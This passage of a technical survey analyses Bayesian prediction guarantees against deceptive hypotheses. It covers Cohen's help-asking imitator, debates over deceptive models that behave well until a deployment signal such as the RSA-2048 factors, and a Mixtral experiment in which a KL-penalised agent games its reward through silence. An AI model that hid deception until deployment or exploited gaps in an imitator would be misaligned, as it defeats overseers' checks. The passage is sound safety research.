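The theorem assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound approaches zero as p does, so sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely. The theorem holds however bad the event is. Cohen and colleagues regard this as an advantage over earlier work on imitation, because people may have very good reasons for never letting certain things happen.

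The bound depends heavily on w. Since α must be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. For w = 2^-100, α one hundredth of that, and two possible actions, s is about 10^128, whereas a plain mixture with the same w makes at most 15 confident errors. The bound depends on p only through its logarithm. A slightly sharper bound from the proof falls below 1 only when p is less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). At realistic sizes, the theorem is therefore useful only for events that the demonstrator would almost never allow. For an event the demonstrator would never allow, the probability is zero as long as the true model stays in the leading set.

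In practice the imitator may need far fewer questions than the bound allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of the agent and α = 10^-14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client left. The theorem's s is about 2 × 10^50 in this case, so the bound is extremely loose. But none of the models was designed to wait for a good moment to err, so the simulation provides little evidence of how many questions deceptive models could force.

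### How many questions deception can force

In a reply to Michael Cohen's announcement, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case that sets a minimum on the number of questions. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses about a human whose choices involve no randomness, and only one is true. The imitator faces N decisions, and a wrong choice at any of them could be catastrophic. At each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. At all but one of the decisions, that hypothesis is false, and its disagreement is a false alarm about a safe action. At the remaining decision, it is the true hypothesis, and all the others predict the same catastrophic action.

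The imitator can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask every time. Most answers eliminate only one of the N hypotheses, so the number of questions grows with N, which is 1/w. For w = 2^-100, that is about 10^30 questions. Christiano thought the true weight of a model of a human was probably lower than 2^(−10^14). Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case, and added that the bound in the paper was worse.

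Other bounds for learners that may decline to answer also grow with the number of hypotheses. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a learner that predicts only when all surviving hypotheses agree. Every abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses the learner abstains at most N − 1 times. When outcomes are random, the bound in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) grows slightly faster than the number of hypotheses.

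Plaut and colleagues prove a similar result for learners in general. In the worst case, a learner whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would always avoid one. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary online learning can handle, and that an action that is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. The rate of questions and the total risk beyond the mentor's own can then both approach zero. Their method needs no prior over hypotheses, but the similarity assumption excludes a deceptive hypothesis that changes its behaviour abruptly in one rare situation.

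Cohen replied to Christiano that most hypotheses are not so well matched. If the first observation is a paragraph of ordinary text, at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth would probably predict something else. In this early phase, each answer removes a large share of the wrong hypotheses, and the number of questions grows only with log(1/w). The slow phase begins when the remaining wrong hypotheses can all predict well and err only on purpose.

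Vanessa Kosoy turned this into a method with a much better bound, again for a human whose choices involve no randomness. It needs two numbers:

- δ is a known lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight, so the learner can discard every hypothesis that has less.
- ε is a known upper limit on the combined prior weight of all deceptive hypotheses.

With two possible actions, the learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that favour each. If all of them agree, or if one side outweighs the other by more than ε, the learner acts without asking. Otherwise, it asks. When the margin exceeds ε, deceptive hypotheses cannot have decided the outcome, because removing all of them would leave the same side ahead.

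While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. This phase takes roughly log(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis with weight δ or more, from a total of around ε, which takes at most about ε/δ questions. The whole number is therefore of order

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

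If δ is 2^-100 and ε is 2^-90, the learner needs around 90 questions in the first phase and about 1,000 in the second. In Christiano's case, nearly all the weight is on bad hypotheses, so ε is close to 1. Since δ is 1/N, the bound is again about N. Kosoy assumed that any predictor using only non-deceptive hypotheses is safe, and that asking never makes a safe course of action unsafe. Christiano accepted that the method settled the question for humans whose choices are deterministic, and expected a bound of order (ε/δ)² for humans whose choices vary at random.

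### Deceptive weight against true weight

Under Kosoy's bound, the number of questions depends on the ratio ε/δ, so a tiny prior on the truth does not in itself make that number large. The same ratio determines how badly a plain mixture errs at the critical moment, as it did with the deceptive coin rule.

Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2^100 or more. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, the ratio reaches 2^100 if the intended model is only 100 bits longer than an effective deceptive one. If both were about a trillion bits long, their lengths would differ by one part in ten billion.

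Cohen's best guess was that the deceptive model would be longer, because it has to work out the truth and also decide when and how to deceive. The part that works out the truth should therefore be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A deceptive reasoner might find a compact way to reconstruct a human that nobody had written down directly. He added that if Cohen's argument held, developers could just use the simplest model that fits the data and wouldn't need a method for asking questions. Cohen agreed and described the work as insurance against being wrong about this. The rest of the exchange depends on the ratio, which neither of them could calculate.

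Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether the number of deceptive hypotheses, rather than their weight, would increase the number of questions. Cohen pointed out that one question is enough to expose a single deceptive model, even if it has a thousand times the truth's weight. Christiano answered that if a deceptive model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there should be around 2^100 variants of it that are also shorter, since anyone could pad it with useless bits. Cohen expected many variants to err at the same few important moments, so that one answer would eliminate them together. Spreading their errors over more moments would exhaust the demonstrator and help deceptive models as a group, but no single model would gain by it. Christiano thought that competent models would avoid moments when the imitator was likely to ask. One answer would eliminate all the padded copies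 that behave identically, so the number of questions depends on how many different moments the variants would choose, which we can't learn by counting programs.

### Later versions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same leading set to block dangerous actions. Each leading hypothesis gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the system rejects the action if the highest of these probabilities is above a threshold. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the probability it gives cannot be higher than that maximum.

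They tried this in a game with ten actions, where too large a reward triggered an explosion. With α close to zero, the system rejected almost everything, so it had few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that used the ordinary posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had no deceptive hypotheses, so it measured how much reward is lost through caution but did little to test whether caution helps.

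*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) extends the idea to an agent that seeks reward. The agent's prior includes the possibility that any event that has never happened before will be followed by a terrible reward, −L, forever. A sufficiently novel event therefore lowers the agent's expected reward enough that it hands control to a mentor. These safety handovers happen at only a constant number of steps, although exploration adds others that become rarer over time. The agent's performance guarantee still depends on the prior weight of the true environment.

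A learned network would only approximate such a mixture. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates how accurate the network must be to make the same decision as the mixture about handing over. If its probabilities for whole histories are off by b, the expected reward must be more than (L + 1) × b away from the threshold for handing over. With L = 99, an error of 1% requires a margin of more than 1, as large as the whole range of positive rewards. The paper also warns that the histories that matter for safety may be rare in training, and an approximation is least reliable on rare histories.

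### The conditions

The cap on total loss depends on four conditions. A mixture over tasks can meet a condition that a mixture over networks fails, or the reverse.

1. The true hypothesis is in the class, with positive prior weight. If w were zero, log(1/w) would be infinite. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that a nearby hypothesis can take its place, but the cap then rises by the divergence between the two over the whole sequence. A difference of a thousandth of a bit per outcome adds 1,000 bits over a million outcomes, ten times the budget in the example.
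2. Predictions come from the weighted average of all the hypotheses. A predictor that follows only the heaviest one can make about 1/w errors instead of about log(1/w). Cohen and colleagues replace the average with a minimum over the leading models, so their imitator must be able to compare the predictions of several models at once.
3. The predictor updates the weights after every outcome, during use as well as in training. Only then do its step-by-step forecasts multiply to ξ(x), as the proof requires. If the weights were frozen at 1,024 to one in favour of the deceptive hypothesis, every false prediction it made would cost another 10 bits, without limit. Cohen and colleagues' imitator updates whenever the demonstrator acts, and they accept that its training never ends.
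4. The data come from the true source. The inequality holds for any sequence, but if the data come from elsewhere, the "true" hypothesis may itself predict badly, and staying close to it is no protection. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that learns about harm from records. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" agree while the records are accurate. If someone tampers with the records, the data favour the hypothesis about recording, and the weight of the one that people care about falls.

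## What the guarantee gives if the mixture is over tasks in the context

For inference within a context, the usefulness of the cap on total error depends on how well a frozen network meets each of the four conditions as it reads a prompt.

### The conditions while a model reads

The network meets the averaging condition approximately. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) points out that any trained transformer only comes close to the exact Bayesian forecast.

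Updating also continues during use, but only as long as the context lasts. A frozen network starts the next conversation from the same prior, so a deceptive source exposed in one conversation regains its full prior weight in the next. The cap of log(1/w) therefore applies to each context separately. If the true source has weight 2^-20, the mixture can lose up to 20 bits in every conversation. That is enough for three forecasts that give the true token a probability of 1% or less, so a million conversations could contain three million such errors.

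Realizability is harder to check, because the hypotheses are the sources of text in the training distribution. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds that a prompt can make a nearly Bayesian network behave optimally on a single task that had support in training. A prompt may be unable to do this for a mixture of several tasks, even if each had support, because a typical long prompt drives the posterior towards one task. A user may therefore find no prompt that keeps the posterior spread across two sources. Nobody can calculate w for a real prompt to a frontier model either, because researchers know the model's training distribution only implicitly, as the paper notes.

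The last condition is that the data come from the true source. This can hold while the network processes text that someone else wrote, but it fails when the network generates text, because each sampled token is added to the context and treated as if the source had produced it. Sampling from a mixture token by token is equivalent to picking one source according to the posterior and sampling the whole reply from it. If the posterior after a prompt puts 1% of its weight on a deceptive author, about one reply in a hundred will be what that author would have written, with no data from the true source to correct it.

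### What a deceptive author can do

Within those limits, the bound restricts the influence of any deceptive author or process that might have written the context. Suppose 5% of the product reviewers in the training text are paid to review nine products honestly and then praise the tenth whatever its quality, while the other 95% are always honest. Both kinds review the first nine products honestly, so the mixture's weights are unchanged after those reviews. If the reviewer is honest, the mixture's total excess loss is at most log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits.

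Reading more reviews before the tenth would not help. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the error from confusing types of task shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, but they assume that each example is, on average, evidence against every wrong type. A deceptive source violates this assumption until a moment it chooses, so before then only its low prior weight limits the damage.

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a good predictor might give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, much like the simulated aliens in Rohin Shah's later example. Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such beings would have to pick our world from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. The hypothesis that the data come directly from that distribution leaves out the beings, so it should be simpler and have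 more prior weight. In effect, they argue that the ratio of deceptive to true weight is small, but they don't estimate it.

A second worry, from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, is that a model might conclude that its context is the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continue it accordingly. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author does not know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the author's story would not contain a working plan. This is a good answer to worries about human extinction, the subject of their paper, but not to worries about smaller harms, because human authors can write working malware or a convincing false diagnosis.

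### Two networks with no Bayes gap

The guarantee doesn't limit what the network itself might do, because the network is not one of the hypotheses it averages. Two networks for the bag of coins show why. Their training records contain only heads and tails, but users can also enter a third symbol, a star.

Both networks give the exact mixture's forecast after every record that contains only heads and tails. After any record with a star, network A gives heads a probability of 0.5, and network B gives whatever probability serves some aim of its own. The Bayes gap weights a network's divergence from the mixture in each context by how often that context occurs in training. Both networks have a Bayes gap of exactly zero, because they match the mixture on every record without a star and records with a star never occur in training.

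The mixture cannot determine which network predicts correctly after a star. Both coin rules give a record containing a star a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would have to divide zero by zero. Evidence in the context cannot expose network B either, because the posterior weights are assigned to the coins rather than the networks. More training on the same distribution would not separate the networks, since both already have the lowest possible loss. Cohen and Hutter argue separately that gradient updates would gradually remove a deceptive network, but the cap on a mixture over tasks does not support that claim about training.

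Wakayama and Suzuki give a limit on how much the Bayes gap can change when inputs shift, but this limit does not exclude network B. A network that changes its behaviour abruptly at one symbol can be extremely sensitive to its inputs, and that sensitivity makes the limit very loose.

### Rare contexts and small gaps

Real training text makes very few contexts strictly impossible, and real networks have a gap above zero. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much of the guarantee still holds. Suppose a network's total log-loss per sequence averages η bits more than the mixture's. In a task with prior weight w, the exact mixture's total squared error is at most of order log(1/w), and the network's can be larger by an amount of order η/w.

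They use a construction much like network B to show that this extra term is unavoidable. Suppose a task always produces the same sequence of zeros and ones, and the mixture gives the beginning of that sequence probability q. An altered network guesses at random for the N symbols after that beginning. Each guess adds at most one bit to the loss, and training reaches this context with probability q, so the alteration adds at most q × N to the gap.

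If q is 2^-30, about one in a billion, and η is 0.00001 bits, the network can guess at random 10,737 times in a row. Or it can, more than a thousand times, give the true symbol a probability of only 0.1%. If the task has weight 2^-30, the exact mixture can give the true symbol a probability that low at most three times in the whole sequence.

None of this is visible in the network's average extra squared error, which is at most 0.69 × η when tasks occur as often as they did in training. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models with strong benchmark scores can do badly in rare environments. Conversely, *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) points out that a nearly Bayesian network may, by accident, predict a particular task better than the mixture does.

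Developers can limit the extra error on a rare family of tasks by giving it a larger share of the training data. If the share is λ, the average extra error is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. This helps only with families that the developers think to include.

### A predictor trained to abstain

In the February 2021 discussion of Michael Cohen's imitator, Vanessa Kosoy proposed using in-context inference on purpose. Developers would generate many synthetic worlds from a broad prior, for example by running random programs, with shorter programs more likely and a limit on computing time. A network would read data from each world and either forecast the next outcome or abstain, which in real use would mean asking the user. The developers know the true probabilities in a synthetic world, so they can give each forecast the reward

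reward = 1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε) ÷ (q + ε)

where p is the network's probability for an outcome, q is the true probability, and δ and ε are numbers between 0 and 1. Abstaining earns 0. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect forecast earns 0.1, while giving 50% to an outcome whose true probability is 1% earns about −22. If the only alternative to a perfect forecast is an error of that size, forecasting pays only when the chance of the error is below about 0.45%. Kosoy thought this particular formula was probably not quite right but that something similar might work.

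After training, the frozen network would treat real-world data as one more context. Mistakes during training would be harmless, because a synthetic world gives a deceptive process almost no information about the real world.

Evan Hubinger objected that training a network on a reward does not guarantee that the network will pursue it. Cohen's imitator keeps many models and acts only on their consensus, so it acts only when the true model agrees, whereas a single trained network has no such check. Kosoy replied that developers could compare the network's reward with the theoretical maximum and with the zero it would earn by always abstaining. If they tested the network in n synthetic worlds, running it in each one for as long as they planned to use it, they could reduce the probability of failure to the order of 1/n.

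Hubinger thought this might work for a network that fails at random, but not for one that waits for a sign that training is over. The sign could be the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a code-breaking challenge. Developers who do not know the factors cannot include them in a test. Hubinger added that almost any text from the internet would help a network tell whether it was still in training, for instance by revealing the year.

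Kosoy answered that the network would see no internet text in training. It would be trained in one random world and used in another drawn from the same prior, so it would have no way to distinguish training from use. Hubinger doubted that a network trained this way could compete with others. He argued that successful architectures suit the kinds of data common in our world, and that later fine-tuning on real data would probably outweigh any benefit from synthetic training.

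Kosoy's case for competitiveness began with a predictor that deliberately produces a false forecast. The predictor must contain the information that the forecast is false, so another algorithm of about the same complexity could use that information to abstain. Hubinger thought the second algorithm would be much harder to reach with a search such as SGD, because an honest network would have to encode the whole intended objective. Hubinger argued that a simple network could work out deceptive plans as it runs, without storing them in its weights, and that almost any aim would lead it to behave well in training. Kosoy replied that the reward in the proposal was short to encode, and that Hubinger's model explained failures after a change in the data, which the proposal was designed to avoid.

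*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) provides some evidence that synthetic training can be useful. It trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Larger networks did better, and large transformers transferred what they had learned to other tasks. However, the networks received no reward for abstaining, and the result does not show that they could compete with models trained on real text.

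### The dispute over realizability

Kosoy suspected that Hubinger's real objection was to realizability, the assumption that the true model has some prior weight, which Cohen's theorem also makes. Hubinger did not see the relevance, because if SGD finds something like the MAP hypothesis, that assumption helps little when a deceptive model has more weight than the true one.

Hubinger applied "realizability" to the networks that SGD might find, while Kosoy applied it to the worlds that might produce the data. For Kosoy, it meant that one can treat the real world as a draw from the training prior, which makes training and use indistinguishable. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lay in that assumption on this definition, but seriously questioned whether it would hold in practice.

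If it does hold, network B can still exist, but in use it never meets a context that could not have occurred in training. Rare contexts remain a problem. Suppose a network fails in only one world, ours, which has a prior weight of 2^-100. Developers would need about 10^30 test worlds to have a good chance of finding the failure. Kosoy's figure of 1/n is an average over worlds drawn from the prior, so it is reassuring only if ours is a fairly typical draw.

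Li and Teng's work allows for a less typical one. They suppose that the worlds met in use come from a different prior, which gives no world more than C times its weight in training. The network's average squared error then exceeds that of the best predictor for the new prior by at most

0.69 × (√(log₂ C) + √(C × η))²

With η = 0.00001 bits, this is about 7 when C is 1,000 and about 8,250 when C is 2^30. Even the choice of programming language for the synthetic worlds affects C. If program lengths in two languages differ by up to c bits, C can be as large as 4^c.

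### An optimiser held close to an imitator

Rare contexts can also become common because an agent seeks them out. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) warns that an agent trained to maximise reward can easily steer a frozen in-context predictor into situations that the predictor's training covered too little. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an agent can cause trouble even if the predictor is an exact Bayesian mixture.

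Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning while penalising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model that imitates human text. If the penalty's strength τ is 0.05 and one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the others', that answer's odds under the best policy, as given by Fan's formula, are e^10 (about 22,000) times its odds under the base model. An answer with a base probability of one in 22,000 then becomes about as likely as all the others combined. Only an answer with a base probability of zero is certain never to be produced.

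A Bayesian imitator can seldom give an action zero probability, because it has seen too little of its demonstrator to rule out every action the demonstrator would never take. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.014 bits, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of 6.64 bits from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Training makes the person's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty limits the agent's divergence from the imitator, but neither limits the agent's divergence from the person.

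The main theorem concerns an agent that meets an event E for the first time. Let U be the agent's utility function, which scores whole histories, and let v be any value below the best expected utility available. Then some policy achieves more than v while its divergence from the Bayesian imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, u is v times the probability that the imitator's mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The imitator's prior covers all computable hypotheses and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program. The bound does not depend on the demonstrator's character or the length of the agent's remaining life.

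For every hypothesis, the proof constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts the actions of a policy that achieves more than v. The twin's program needs extra code only for E, for U and for a search that stops at the target u. If this extra code is Δ bits long, the twin has at least 2^-Δ times the original's prior weight. Their predictions are identical before E, so the ratio is the same when E happens. The twins together therefore hold at least 2^-Δ of the posterior, and the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits.

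The last step again uses dominance, the property that caps the loss when a hypothesis is true. Dominance also makes a deceptive hypothesis easy to imitate.

An agent can save its KL budget by copying the imitator until a suitable event occurs. More demonstrations hardly help, because there are always simple events still to come, such as the trillionth time step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem matters for safety if policies with nearly maximal utility are dangerous, and the paper cites earlier work to support that premise.

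The guarantee does not necessarily hold for a language model. The proof requires a prior that includes every twin, but a model's prior over authors comes from its training text and might give some twins much less weight, or none.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model that was then close to the state of the art. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a second model judged the reply to be. Each 256-token conversation had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

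The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and silence from the teacher tended to produce more silence. The agent with a budget of 20 nats used much of it at the start to establish this pattern, and continuing the pattern then used very little. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agent produced the same pattern less reliably. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

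A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it. When they doubled the conversations' length but kept the total budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

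The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out, while diverging little from the imitator. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, and it did not involve waiting for a new event. The researchers did three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

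KL penalties have still been useful in later practical work. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, and a small penalty kept the agents' choices from narrowing too early and made offline test scores a better guide to success in live tasks. These benefits in ordinary training don't show that a penalty would restrain an agent looking for a gap in the imitator's knowledge.

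Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the mixture with the earlier imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model is among that imitator's leading models, staying close to the imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator, and no finite KL budget allows an action that the demonstrator would never take.

The imitator would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to approximate it. It needs a separate forecast for each leading hypothesis, but an ordinary language model outputs only one combined forecast.

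## What the guarantee gives if the mixture is over networks in training

If the hypotheses are whole networks, a deceptive network is one of them, and the cap on total error limits the damage it can do. A mixture over tasks doesn't limit this damage, because its hypotheses don't include the network itself. But developers train one network and freeze it rather than run a mixture over networks, so they skip most of the steps the guarantee depends on.

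### A bound for averaging over every setting of the weights

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proved a bound for the learner that developers don't run. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all settings of a network's weights within a large box. For each input it has to forecast a yes-or-no label. It averages the forecasts of all the networks, weighted by the posterior, and updates the posterior after every label. Choose any single network as a reference. Over N predictions, the learner's expected total log-loss in bits is at most

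the reference network's expected total log-loss + C(ε) + N × ε

Here ε is a tolerance that can take any value, and C(ε) is the number of bits needed to locate the reference network in weight space to within that tolerance. Another network matches the reference if, for every possible input and either label, the log probabilities the two networks assign differ by at most ε bits. If matching networks fill a fraction 2^-1000 of the box, C(ε) is 1,000.

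The proof uses dominance again, with a region of weight space in place of a single hypothesis. The learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is the average of the networks' probabilities over the box. Counting every network that doesn't match as zero can only lower this average. Each matching network assigns the sequence at least 2^(−N × ε) times the reference's probability, and matching networks fill a share 2^(−C(ε)) of the box. Multiplying the two factors and taking logarithms gives the bound.

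The tolerance is needed because weights are real numbers, and locating a network exactly could take infinitely many bits. Suppose C is 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 and rises by 332 bits for each tenfold cut in the tolerance. Over a million predictions, the last two terms add up to 2,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001, 1,432 at 0.0001 and 1,674 at 0.00001. Over ten million predictions, the lowest total for these three tolerances is 1,764 bits, at 0.00001. In this example the cap rises by 332 bits each time the number of predictions grows tenfold, whereas the cap for a list of separate hypotheses stays at log(1/w) however many predictions are made.

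Real computers store weights with limited precision, which restores a fixed cap. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the cap is 16 billion bits even for a network that only one setting produces. A cap of that size allows about 2.4 billion forecasts that give the true outcome a probability of 1% or less. Redundancy among the weights lowers the cap by one bit for every bit that can change freely without affecting any forecast.

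For safety, the natural reference is an honest network, meaning one that predicts accurately in every situation. The bound then holds no matter how many deceptive networks are in the average or what share of the box they fill. It doesn't require the inputs to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, as standard singular learning theory does, so it still holds when the kind of input changes between training and use.

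In exchange, Bushnaq's bound requires a stricter match between networks than singular learning theory does. In singular learning theory, two networks can belong to the same region if their average losses on the training distribution are nearly the same, so a network that behaves badly only after a rare signal can count as near an honest one. In Bushnaq's bound it can't, because a match has to hold for every input. Bushnaq notes that one can tighten the bound by leaving out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness. This is risky when the concern is deception, because the signal might be among the inputs left out.

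### What the bound assumes and leaves open

The learner has to update exactly by Bayes' rule after every label, for as long as it is in use. The prior doesn't have to be uniform, since the derivation also works for others, such as a bell curve. Bushnaq uses yes-or-no labels for simplicity and expects the argument to carry over to next-token prediction.

The bound holds even if no network predicts well, but how useful it is depends on whether an accurate network exists and how many bits it takes to locate. Nobody has measured C for a realistic network. Bushnaq asks whether C grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, as the corresponding quantity does in singular learning theory, and whether the Langevin-type sampling used there could estimate C.

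A related open problem is whether a rule that is short as a computer program also takes few bits to locate in weight space. Bushnaq guesses that a learner averaging over programs would do nearly as well as one averaging over networks, apart from the bits needed to describe the architecture. The reverse, that averaging over networks would do nearly as well as averaging over programs, is probably false in general, because the proof applies to any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, and random polynomials are unlikely to favour the same rules as random programs.

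Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate a computer with limited memory, so they seem more promising. In comments on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq explains why the proof still failed for them. If a network stores a program in its neurons, a short program leaves many neurons unused. A large negative bias can switch off an unused neuron, but only if its other weights stay small enough not to switch it on again. To get the full benefit of a short program, all those weights would have to be free to take any value. Because they aren't, the number of bits in the bound is some multiple of the program's length.

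The comment *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* objects to slides in which Bushnaq presented a similar argument. It argues that conditioning a prior over weights on data is typically a completely different learning algorithm from SGD, because SGD only searches locally. It also doubts that the Bayesian version would generalise well for every architecture. One example is a very wide network learning functions of zeros and ones, where exact Bayesian prediction seems to reduce to something like fitting a polynomial, though the comment describes this calculation as loose and possibly wrong. Even if the calculation is right, the example is consistent with Bushnaq's bound, which would be large for an architecture that gives good predictors a tiny share of the weight space.

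### Averaging, redrawing and freezing

It is easiest to work out how much of the guarantee a learner loses by using one network at a time, instead of averaging over networks, when the hypotheses are deterministic. Each hypothesis then makes a definite prediction, so a single error eliminates it.

Let the true hypothesis have prior weight w, and let q_t be the share of the posterior held by hypotheses that are wrong at step t. The outcome at that step removes this share, so the surviving weight is multiplied by 1 − q_t. The true hypothesis always survives, so after any number of steps

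(1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × (1 − q_3) × … ≥ w

Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln(1 − q_t) is at most ln(1/w). Since q_t is never larger than −ln(1 − q_t), the sum of the q_t is also at most ln(1/w). A learner that draws afresh from the posterior at every step errs at step t with probability q_t, so its expected number of errors is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning*, gives this proof for hypotheses with equal weights.

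So the bound still holds if the learner draws one hypothesis instead of averaging, as long as it updates the posterior and draws again. If it keeps a single draw, the calculation fails at the first error, because the learner continues to use a hypothesis that the data have refuted. Suppose 1% of the posterior is on a deceptive network that would make a million false predictions. The expected total is 0.01 errors if the learner redraws, since the first false prediction eliminates the network, and 10,000 if it keeps one draw.

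Now suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights. The first is wrong from step 1 onwards, the second from step 2, and so on up to the 1,023rd, while the last is always right. Training on the first 1,000 steps leaves 24 hypotheses, and 23 of these become wrong over the next 23 steps, one at each step. The errors in the 9,000 steps after training depend on how the learner uses those 24.

| Method | Limit on errors for any sequence | Errors in steps 1,001 to 10,000 |
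|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, updated after every step | 10 | At most 1 |
| Fresh draw at every step, from an updated posterior | 6.9 on average | 2.8 on average |
| One surviving hypothesis, replaced when it fails | 1,023 | Up to 23 |
| One draw after training, never replaced | None | About 8,600 on average |
| Majority vote of the 24, never updated | None | At least 8,988 |

Each error by the vote removes at least half of the surviving hypotheses, so with 1,024 (2^10) hypotheses the vote makes at most 10 errors. A learner that follows one survivor at a time may remove only one hypothesis per error. It would make 1,023 errors if it started at step 1 and took the hypotheses in order.

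The last row shows that freezing causes the damage even when the learner averages. From step 1,013 onwards, at least 13 of the 24 hypotheses are wrong, so a vote that never removes them is wrong at every step. Some of the small regression networks seem to blend two predictors. A trained network that does this is closer to an average than to a draw, but its blend is also fixed once training ends.

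Redrawing reduces the number of errors but not the chance of making at least one. In the example, a learner that redraws has a probability of 23/24 × 22/23 × … × 1/2 = 1/24 of getting through all 23 dangerous steps without an error. A frozen draw avoids every error only if it is the true hypothesis, which also has probability 1/24. If the first error is a catastrophe, the two are equally dangerous. A vote is safer as long as deceptive hypotheses hold less than half of the weight.

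The result for redrawing also assumes that nobody can choose a case after seeing the current draw. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, makes this assumption about an adversary facing a learner that randomizes its predictions. The adversary may know the learner's method and all its past random choices, but not the current one. This assumption can fail for a frozen network, because an attacker can study its behaviour for months before choosing an input on which it fails.

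### What a frozen network keeps

Part of the guarantee still holds for a frozen predictor if future cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data. In the same survey, Shalev-Shwartz describes a simple way to obtain such a predictor, which is to run an updating learner through T training examples and then randomly pick one of the T predictors it used along the way. In expectation, this predictor's error on a new example equals the learner's average error during the run.

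With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and a million training examples, a redrawing learner makes at most 6.9 expected errors during training, so the frozen predictor errs on at most about seven new cases in a million. That rate is low, but it would still allow about 7,000 errors in a billion uses. The bound also holds only if the distribution stays the same. A deceptive network might err only when its input shows that it is in use, for example by containing the factors of RSA-2048, as in Hubinger's example. The training distribution never produced such cases, so the average over that distribution contains no information about them.

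The lecture notes warn, more simply, that a limit on the total number of errors does not mean the learner ever identifies the true hypothesis. If it sees the same example repeatedly, it makes few mistakes, but a large set of hypotheses still fits. When a new kind of case arrives, a learner that is still updating can rule out the wrong hypotheses after a few errors, but a frozen network can't.

### Odds that the training data leave alone

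If an honest network and a deceptive one give every training example the same probability, the odds between them stay at the prior odds however many examples there are, as with the two coin rules that agreed for a thousand tosses. For a uniform prior over weights, the prior odds are the ratio of the volumes of weight space that produce each kind of behaviour.

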